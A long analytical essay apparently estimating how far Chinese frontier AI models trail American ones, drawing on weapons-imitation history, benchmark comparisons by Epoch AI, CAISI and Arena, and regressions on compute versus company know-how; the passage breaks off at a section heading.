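*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become harder to copy over the past century. It compares two rising powers, Germany and China. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made every existing one obsolete, and Germany matched it within three to five years. The United States put the F-22 stealth fighter into service in 2005. China began work on a rival in the late 1990s and commissioned the J-20 in 2017, but Gilli and Gilli still judged it inferior to the F-22 in 2019.

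China had far better access to its rival's technology than Germany did. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including stealth fighter designs. China also examined an American stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999, hired engineers from Western companies and bought Russian engines to study. Germany had little foreign help and at first ignored much of the intelligence it received.

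Gilli and Gilli explain the difference by complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. More components mean more ways for one to interfere with another, and in a modern jet engine an error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter. Their argument has two parts:

- An imitator needs specialised laboratories, tools and workers before it can use what it has copied. German shipbuilders could borrow methods from civilian industry, but fighter manufacturers increasingly need equipment that no civilian company has. In the Cold War, for example, Soviet spies obtained information on how to make quiet American submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The Soviet Union later bought suitable machines from a subsidiary of Toshiba, in breach of Western export controls.
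- Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that people acquire it through experience and can't fully write it down. It is also spread over large organisations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35, so one defector could reveal only a fraction of what they knew.

Even the original maker can lose tacit knowledge. When American engineers needed more of the nuclear warhead material code-named Fogbank, they found few records of how their predecessors had made it in the 1980s, and most of the experts had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

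Engines were China's clearest weakness. It spent about $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 developing an engine for its combat aircraft, and a more advanced one meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. Copying also saved little money. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates that a J-20 cost $100 million to $120 million and an F-22 about $143 million, a saving of 16 to 30%.

Published science did not help much either. Gilli and Gilli point out in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that a Soviet physicist explained in a 1962 journal article how to reduce radar reflections, but American engineers built the first stealth aircraft. The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China was still ahead of every country except the United States. Gilli and Gilli replied that second place may be worth little in a contest between aircraft and radar, where a few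 loose fasteners can make an aircraft detectable.

China has since solved part of the engine problem. A J-20 with Chinese engines made its public debut in 2021, according to Li (2026) in *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A, J-20S stealth*. Newdick (2026) reports in *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* that such engines became standard on production aircraft. The stronger WS-15, which China designed for supersonic cruising (sustained supersonic flight without afterburners), may still not be in regular service. The upgraded J-20s at an air show rehearsal on 4 December 2026 had the older engines. A commentator on Chinese state television says that the existing engines already allow supersonic cruising. If the commentator is wrong, the American lead in this component has lasted about 21 years.

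### Memory chips

Japan's rise in memory chips is the usual example of a state helping its companies overtake the leader. In 1976 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry brought Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba into a four-year research programme on denser chips. It cost around 70 billion yen, and the state paid about two-fifths. A shared laboratory worked on problems common to all five, such as printing finer circuit patterns.

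DRAM is the standard working memory of computers, and Intel sold the first commercially successful DRAM chip in 1970. By the early 1980s Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in DRAM. Intel left the business in 1985, and by 1986 Japanese companies had roughly three-quarters of the world market.

The US government responded with trade and industrial policy. In a 1986 agreement, Japan promised to stop selling chips below cost and to open its market to foreign chips. The next year, the Reagan administration decided that Japan had not complied and imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. American chipmakers also formed a research consortium, Sematech, which received $100 million a year in federal subsidies, according to Mansfield's *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*.

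Japan's lead in memory lasted about a decade. South Korea's Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in the early 1990s, after heavy investment and at a time when the 1986 agreement had helped keep prices up. The United States did not win back the lead in memory, and American companies recovered their position in the chip industry as a whole mainly through microprocessors.

People still dispute how much the Japanese state contributed. Supporters of the programme argue that it spared five companies from each paying for the same basic research, and that earlier protection of the home market had allowed them to grow. Sceptics reply that the companies paid most of the bill, did most of the work in their own laboratories and were already investing heavily. The companies also had banks willing to wait for returns, good quality control and large electronics divisions that bought their chips. The same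 ministry's next big computing programme, the Fifth Generation project of 1982, aimed to develop computers for AI but produced no comparable commercial success. The evidence is therefore consistent with the modest claim that state money can speed up companies that are already close to the frontier and know what they need to build.

### Invention and spread

Ding cites Japan as evidence that leading in an important industry is not enough to overtake a rival in overall productivity. Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but he argues that the United States stayed ahead because computers spread more widely through its economy and its universities trained many more people in computing.

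He finds the same pattern in two earlier industrial revolutions. Britain rose in the first because it had many mechanics who could install and adapt iron machinery, including machinery based on foreign ideas. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. American colleges supported this by training many ordinary mechanical engineers, though Europe still had better scientists.

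This account competes with an older theory, in which a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits while they last. Three cases can't settle which theory is right, and each case has other explanations. The United States had a huge home market and plentiful resources in the late 19th century. Japan's growth slowed after property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s, leaving its banks with bad loans for years. It might have slowed even if Japanese companies had used computers more widely. Ding's cases also provide little evidence about how long a leader keeps the best version of a technology. In weapons, the best version can decide a battle long before the technology affects productivity.

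### Which cases resemble AI

An AI model is easier to copy than any of these weapons, but the machines used to train it are not. The table separates the information followers could obtain from the things they had to make or find.

| Technology | Lead time | Available as information | Had to be made or found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship | 3 to 5 years | Layout of the guns | Turbines, armour, guns |
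| Atomic bomb | 49 months | Bomb design, production route | Uranium, reactors |
| Stealth fighter | 12 years, to an inferior aircraft | Blueprints, stolen files | Engines, flight software, precise manufacturing |
| Frontier AI model | About 7 months | Papers, model outputs, sometimes weights | Chips, data centres |

Model weights have no real equivalent in the other cases. A follower that steals a fighter's blueprints still has to build the aircraft, but one that obtains a model's weights can run the model immediately on suitable chips. However, the weights don't give it the ability to make the next model.

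Published methods spread more like the knowledge in Mansfield's surveys, where rivals soon learned what a company had done. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how quickly knowledge spread among American companies, and found a typical lag of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Both lags are far longer than the current gap in AI, partly because it takes time to turn someone else's idea into a citable result.

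Compute is more like uranium or a precision milling machine. But a follower can sometimes buy, rent or smuggle chips, so they are less of a barrier than a material it has to mine. The machines for making advanced chips are closer to jet engines, because building them takes extreme precision as well as experience that few companies have.

It is less clear how hard it is to transfer the know-how needed for a large training run. Laboratories learn by trial and error which experiments are worth scaling up and how to rescue a run that goes wrong, and some of that knowledge must be tacit. But a failed software experiment sets a laboratory back days or weeks, while a fighter engine takes years to build and test. Gilli and Gilli expected AI to make weapons even harder to imitate, because it adds to their complexity. That may prove right for autonomous aircraft, but Chinese laboratories have matched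 successive American language models within months. If training know-how were as hard to transfer as jet-engine skills, the gap should have been much longer, even with the help of stolen or published methods.

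## Benchmark comparisons: the length of the American lead

The seven-month American lead cited so far is an average that Epoch AI calculated from test scores up to the end of 2025. Other estimates from 2026 run from a few weeks to nine months. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests people use and how they convert scores into a lead in time.

### How a score becomes months

Epoch AI first combines many benchmarks into one index. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. A model's expected score is:

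expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula fits the real scores as closely as possible. Models therefore don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, and a good score on a hard benchmark counts for more than a good score on an easy one. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for every other model.

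Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. For each day, it takes the score of the best Chinese model available and finds the last time the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap for that day is the time since then.

For example, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it scored 154.0. The best Chinese model at the time, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3, which is 8.7 points less. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So:

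8.7 ÷ 14 × 12 = 7.5 months

Comparing release dates gives nearly the same result. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, was the first American model to score more than a point above Qwen3-Max, and it came out seven months before Gemini 3 Pro. At the earlier pace of six points a year, 8.7 points would have meant a gap of 17 months.

The 14-month maximum dates from when Chinese developers were trying to match GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the index for about a year, and no model since has led for even four months. The maximum therefore reflects one unusually early model more than the lead in a typical year.

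### The gap in 2026

Epoch's country comparison stops in December 2025, but its later scores allow an update to 1 September 2026. The table lists every Chinese model that set a national record on the index this year. Because new models raise the record in jumps, the American lead can reasonably be counted from two dates. The longer estimate starts at the release of the last American record-setting model that the Chinese model equalled. The shorter estimate starts at the next American record, which was clearly higher.

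| Chinese model | Release in 2026 | Score | Longer estimate | Shorter estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 148.2 | 7.6 months | 5.7 months |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March | 149.4 | 5.7 months | 4.4 months |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 150.9 | 6.0 months | 4.6 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | 6.4 months | 5.0 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.6 | 6.0 months | 5.2 months |
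| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 5.3 months | 4.4 months |

These figures all measure the gap on release days, when it is smallest. The gap then grows by a day every day until a Chinese model sets a new record. K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when Moonshot released it, but 5.9 to 6.8 months behind by 1 September, because no Chinese model had beaten it. Averaged over every day from January to August, the gap was between 6.0 and 7.3 months, about the same as Epoch's figure for 2023 to 2025. Journalists tend to write about the gap when a new Chinese model comes out, so their estimates will usually be low.

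The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the American scores are right and K3's true score lies in that interval, the gap at its release could have been anywhere from about three to seven months. If Qwen 3.6 Plus had scored just a tenth of a point lower, its gap would have been more than a month longer, because it would no longer have counted as equal to GPT-5 Pro. Epoch has since moved the index to a new statistical method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents it as giving better-justified estimates of this uncertainty. Scores from before and after the change may not be exactly comparable.

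### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In May 2026, CAISI published its eight-month estimate for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, based on nine benchmarks in five equally weighted domains: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI used a statistical method similar to Epoch's but applied it to individual tasks, assuming that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty.

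V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 13. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. The American model closest to V4 Pro was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results showed a much smaller gap. In those results, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI's tests included several that DeepSeek had not reported, two of them non-public, and CAISI says it chose its benchmarks in advance.

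The difference may arise because DeepSeek tuned its model to well-known tests. V4 Pro solved 74% of SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, but only 44% of CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language. However, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini shows the same pattern, with 73% on the public test and 41% on the private one, so the private test may just be harder. DeepSeek could also have picked benchmarks that favored its model without training for them.

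There are other reasons for caution about CAISI's figure:

- Most of the gap comes from three of the nine benchmarks. On abstract reasoning, for instance, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 Pro 46%, but on graduate-level science questions the scores were 96% and 90%.
- Outsiders can't rerun the private tests, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the tasks.
- CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has a political interest in the result. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

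CAISI has nevertheless published results that favour DeepSeek. In 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than its American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Epoch's scores also support the comparison with GPT-5, with V4 Pro at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150.

The eight-month lag is better read as DeepSeek's than as China's, because Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days before DeepSeek released V4 Pro, and K2.6 scored nearly two points higher on Epoch's index.

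### The joint test of Kimi K3

The British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, but only on hacking. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each step it takes from triggering a flaw to seizing control of the program. K3 scored 32%, and the leading American models averaged 76% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

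The difference was largest at the final and most dangerous step, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. K3 never reached it, while the best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. UK AISI and CAISI also had the models attack a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two most reliable American models.

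The institutes called these results preliminary and did not convert them into a lead in months. K3's overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The difference in what an ordinary customer could do with each model would therefore be smaller.

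Earlier in the year, Britain's AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Through most of 2025, the gap for open-weight models had been six to ten months. AISI warned that this did not predict whether later open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. K3's results suggest that open-weight models had not repeated those jumps by July.

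### "Effectively closed"

By contrast, Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, concluded in April 2026 that the performance gap between the two countries "has effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). In March, Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rival.

That percentage comes from Arena, a website where people read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The American model was 39 points ahead, on ratings of a little over 1,400. In a chess-style system, the chance that the higher-rated model wins a comparison is:

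1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 56%

Voters therefore preferred the American model in about 56 of every 100 comparisons, excluding ties. This lead is modest, but expressing it as 2.7% makes it seem negligible.

The percentage has no real meaning because the rating scale has no true zero. Only differences between ratings affect the predicted votes. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the American model would still win 56% of comparisons, but its lead would shrink to 1.6%.

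Epoch's and CAISI's scales have the same problem. GPT-5.5 scored 6% higher than V4 Pro on Epoch's index and 58% higher on CAISI's, yet both organisations thought V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5.

Arena also measures something narrower than overall capability. Many of its users ask everyday questions that both models can answer well, and some probably vote for the answer with the nicer style. A model could do well there and still be months behind on long programming jobs or research mathematics. Business Today also reports the AI Index's finding that DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. On Epoch's index, R1 was three points below OpenAI's o1.

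Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, also reports the gap as a percentage. Its figure was 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it had fallen to about 3%. If the method stayed the same, the decline is some evidence that Chinese models were catching up.

### Why the estimates differ

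The choice of benchmarks can change the estimated lead by several months. Using Epoch's index, scaling01 calculated that K3 lagged by four to five months. The same method gave only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. More than half of that index consists of short programming problems and tasks for AI agents. scaling01 thinks it measures everyday usefulness rather than general capability. That seems fair, though a customer may care more about usefulness.

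Developers' own results are even more selective. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Two-thirds of the tests involved images or agent tasks. The tests included little advanced mathematics and nothing on hacking, biology, chemistry or very long documents. In Epoch's own test of research-level mathematics, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

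Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had similarly mixed results. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026, between GPT-6 Astra at 53 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. But on 60 software tasks in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which require the judgement of a very senior engineer, K3.1 Pro scored 17%, compared with 31% for GPT-6 Astra and 46% for Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did no better than K3.1 Pro, so OpenAI and Anthropic held the American lead on this test. Surge AI sells training data to AI companies, so it is not a disinterested tester.

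The measured gap also depends on release dates. For about two months before K3.1 Pro, Chinese companies put out only minor models while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released a new flagship. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes Chinese commentators wondering whether their country's developers were finished. K3.1 Pro then cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index from 12 points to three. By 4 December the gap was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Measuring the gap only in September, October or December would therefore give a different impression each time, even though Chinese progress over the whole period may have been fairly steady.

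All these comparisons miss models that companies have finished but not yet released. If American and Chinese companies wait equally long before releasing a model, the delays cancel out. scaling01 thinks American companies wait longer because they do more safety testing, which could make the true lead about a month longer than the measured one. American companies may also hold back their strongest models for legal reasons. Indexes can't include models that no outsider has tested, so nobody can say how large this error is.

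Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models shows that a backward-looking gap can understate a lead. Open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. But they are also eight points behind, and the frontier usually takes almost seven months to gain that many points.

A forecast of the gap depends on which trend the forecaster extends. scaling01's 11-month estimate for matching Mythos Preview used the trend for China as a whole, with an uncertainty range of about nine to 14 months. Moonshot's faster trend gave 8.6 months. scaling01 also used a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, which Epoch later put at 157.3. Moonshot would normally take about a month and a half to gain the difference, so the forecast was probably a little too long.

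### Expert estimates and the current range

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, thinks China has caught up. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he wrote after K3's release that it had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months. In *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) cites analysts who said K3 could reduce the gap to weeks. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, puts the American lead at about six months, the low end of the six to nine months that Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra gave.

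Some Chinese researchers are less optimistic than Fedasiuk. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who co-founded Z.ai, said in January 2026 that the gap might be widening. His own company and Moonshot have since released much stronger models, but he also warned against judging the gap by open-weight releases alone, and American companies do keep some of their best work private. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

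Fedasiuk's view is hard to reconcile with the broadest tests. K3 came close to the frontier in some kinds of programming, but it was more than four months behind on Epoch's index and much further behind the best models in hacking. Sullivan's estimate of six months fits the evidence better. A reasonable estimate of the lag in general capability in 2026 is four to eight months, with the lower end applying just after a major Chinese release. On tests of everyday programming and office work, the lag is perhaps one to three months. The forward-looking gap may be nine months or more.

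The American lead was clearly longer when China was still trying to match GPT-4, and it shortened as the frontier sped up, as Nelson and Phelps's model predicts. If index points track the logarithm of effective compute, a seven-month lag at the current pace corresponds in their model to nearly ten months at the pace before reasoning models. But one very early American AI model accounts for much of the difference in the lead, so this is weak support for the theory.

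There has been no clear trend since then. The gap on release days fell from 5.7–7.6 months for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 to 4.4–5.3 months for K3 in July, but errors in the scores could explain a change that small. The average gap for the year to September was almost the same as before. K3.1 Pro might have changed that, but American releases soon restored the gap on the Artificial Analysis index.

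## Statistical decompositions: compute, shared methods and company know-how

Comparing individual models provides far more data than comparing two countries. Developers have released hundreds of models, some trained with over a thousand times as much compute as others, so statisticians can estimate how scores rise with compute and how much they also depend on the release date and the company.

### The MIT regression

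Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this at MIT for 809 models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and worked out its training compute from its size and the amount of text it trained on. They then fitted this equation:

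log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, so a score of 50% has log-odds of zero. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, such as published methods. The company effect, which Mertens and colleagues call "secret sauce", captures what makes one company's models better than their compute and date would predict. The remainder is specific to each model.

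Dividing any effect by 0.79 converts it into tenfold increases in compute. For example, the period effect for models from mid-2024 onwards is 0.69, which equals 0.87 tenfold increases. A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from late 2024.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, the company 14% and the period about 7%, leaving 47% unexplained by these three factors. Among models from the same company, the most efficient tenth can get at least 41 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient tenth. The company share depends on which models are sampled. Mertens and colleagues put it at 14 to 18% in their summary, but it reaches 34% in one of their subsamples.

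Their best-known result, that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, is not a share of this variation. It comes from splitting the scores of two models into parts. Compute's part was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period of their data, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. They also split the improvement from one model to the other, and did the same for the smallest models from major developers to score at least 15%:

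| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model: Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 (5,000 times more) | −1.4 (50 times less) |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company know-how | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounted for more than 100% of the improvement, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, which offset part of the gain from compute. Below the frontier, know-how and shared progress mattered far more. They let Nvidia match an early-2023 score with 1/50 of the compute, and some smaller developers match it with about 1/8,000.

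Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to keep dominating AI without better access to compute. Shared progress helps both the leader and its rivals, so the relevant comparison for a national lead is between compute and company know-how.

### Problems with the 80 to 90% figure

Llama 2 is a poor starting point because four months earlier OpenAI had released GPT-4, a better model trained with about 26 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute would have grown about 14-fold between the midpoints of the study's first and last periods, instead of 5,000-fold. With shared progress worth a factor of 7.5, compute would then account for a little under 60% of the combined gain.

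The compute figures are also uncertain. For large closed models, Mertens and colleagues had to rely on one website's estimates. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. When they repeated the analysis without these estimates, DeepSeek's V3 became the best model in the last period, and compute was still the largest factor.

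That check appears to overstate V3's training compute by a factor of about 18, because Mertens and colleagues seem to have counted all 671 billion of the model's parameters. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, in this case 37 billion. With the lower count, and the same 0.79 for each tenfold increase, compute would explain only about a quarter of the improvement from Llama 2 to V3, the leading Chinese model in the data, and most of the improvement would come from better methods.

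The company effects are hardest to interpret for the developers that matter most to the American lead. The estimates put Microsoft and Nvidia at about 60 times the efficiency of small developers, OpenAI at about 10 times and DeepSeek at 2.3 times. But the efficiency of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI is statistically indistinguishable from that of small developers. OpenAI's 90% range runs from less than half the efficiency of a small developer to nearly 300 times as much.

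A company effect also combines talent, data and help from other models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger Nvidia model and training what was left on the larger model's outputs. The regression counts only the compute for that training. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text written by larger models. Some of what looks like know-how at these two companies is therefore compute used earlier on larger models.

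Experiments cause a similar problem. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), the final runs behind OpenAI's released models took 9.6% of what it spent on research compute in 2024. The regression counts only the final run. If OpenAI used the other 90% to find a better recipe, the regression would attribute the improvement to company know-how, even though it took compute to find. In this respect the regression understates the role of compute.

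Mertens and colleagues used one main benchmark, and their data ends in March 2025. On a mathematics test, compute's share at the frontier was lower, at about 74%, and shared progress was higher, at a factor of 11. They left out ten reasoning models because nobody had published how much compute those models use while answering. Adding them made frontier progress appear less dependent on compute, though compute remained the largest factor. Among the larger models from major developers, ten times as much compute added 0.47 to the log-odds, a little over half the figure for the full sample. The sample is also less varied than it looks, since 770 of the entries come from 211 base models.

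Compute is probably the largest single influence on which models reach the frontier. But the figure of 80 to 90% is too high, and it describes how the frontier moved over two years rather than why one laboratory trails another.

### Methods that work better at scale

The regression assumes that a better method multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. If some methods help large training runs more than small ones, a follower with less compute will gain less from reading the same paper.

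Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, well short of the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

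Two changes behaved differently. One was the move from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. In a test, a transformer needed about an eighth of the compute an LSTM did at low accuracy, and about a twenty-ninth at higher accuracy, which takes more compute. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

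Gundlach and colleagues projected both trends to the scale of 2023, about 10²² operations, and calculated a total gain of 3,360 times. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for 88% of that gain, measured logarithmically. At 10¹⁶ operations, the same eleven years of progress produced a gain of only about 20 times. They conclude that developers with large computing budgets gained far more from new methods than small developers did.

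Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the experiments behind this projection used at most 10¹⁸ operations, about five orders of magnitude below the scale they were meant to explain. The MIT regression provides a weak check. If progress depends on scale, scores should rise faster with compute in later periods. The effect of a tenfold increase in compute did rise, from 0.64 to 0.80, but the difference is small enough that it could be chance.

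Other small-scale experiments also show slow progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained every combination of model designs and datasets published over seven years, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, and better data contributed about three times as much as better designs. They suspect that carefully filtered data matters less for large models, which have room for nearly everything in the data. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found almost the same rate, 1.6-fold a year, in a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible. The contest's techniques worked slightly better on the smaller of its two model sizes, so not all progress favours larger models.

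Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked what would happen to a country that couldn't get more chips. In their tests on small models, methods that work at any scale cut the compute needed by up to 3.5 times, while methods suited to large models gave no benefit or made results worse. Restricting hardware would therefore slow progress without stopping it. The researchers class mixture-of-experts designs as suited to large scale, with the main benefits appearing above 10²³ operations. DeepSeek passed that level with V3, so chip limits would have to be much tighter to prevent China from using such methods.

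Scale-dependent methods affect a capability gap more than a time lag. If a leader and a follower both switch to a design whose advantage grows with compute, the quality gap between their models widens. But a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute still has to increase its compute tenfold to match the leader's current model, and that takes as long as before.

### Converting compute into months

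If two laboratories use equally good methods and their effective compute grows at the same rate, a shortage of compute translates directly into a lag:

lag in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

With tenfold growth a year, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute should be 12 months behind. The observed lag is seven months, which corresponds to a ratio of only 3.8, as in the Nelson–Phelps example. Followers must therefore be making up the remaining factor of 2.6 in other ways, such as distillation, copying or their own inventions.

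Tenfold growth is on the low side. Training compute alone grows fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's best guess is that better methods and data add another factor of ten, which makes 50-fold growth. But its 80% interval for that second factor runs from two to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six. The MIT study's shared progress works out at about 3.5-fold a year. The table shows how much the choice matters for a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute:

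| Yearly gain from methods and data | Growth of effective compute | Predicted lag | Ratio implied by a 7-month lag | Factor followers make up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 17 months | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 1.6-fold | 8-fold | 13 months | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 12 months | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 3.5-fold | 17-fold | 10 months | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 8 months | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 7 months | 9.8 | 1.0 |
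| 50-fold | 250-fold | 5 months | 25 | 0.4 |

On Epoch AI's best guess, the shortage of compute predicts the observed seven-month lag almost exactly, so Chinese laboratories make up none of their disadvantage by other means. At the top of Epoch AI's range, they do worse than their compute would suggest. The same lag is therefore consistent with chips explaining all of it or with Chinese laboratories more than halving their disadvantage by other means.

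The lower growth rates suit this purpose better for two reasons. First, part of the measured gain may come from running older methods at larger scale. A follower gets that part only by adding compute, so it shouldn't count as a separate source of growth. Second, the highest estimates include the followers' own catching up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from an AI safety research group, finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. It tracks the model that has reached each level with the least compute so far, and some of those models learned from ones that used more compute. Growth of 10- to 30-fold seems a fairer basis. At that rate, the predicted lag is eight to 12 months, and followers are left making up a factor of about 1.4 to 2.6.

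The tenfold ratio is uncertain too. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. A hundredfold ratio would double every predicted lag in the table. Epoch AI's data up to January 2025 give a smaller ratio of about eight, because the largest Chinese training runs were then about two years behind the rest of the world's and growing 2.9-fold a year.

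The largest training runs outside China were growing 4.8-fold a year at the time. If the difference from China's growth rate had continued, the ratio of non-Chinese to Chinese training compute would have widened by about two-thirds every year. Assuming effective compute grows 30-fold a year, China's lag would have lengthened by nearly two months a year, but the measured lag has stayed roughly level. Either Chinese laboratories sped up their purchases of compute, or they have been getting better at working with less. Both may have happened, since Epoch AI later found that the gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically.

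### Spending, and who invents

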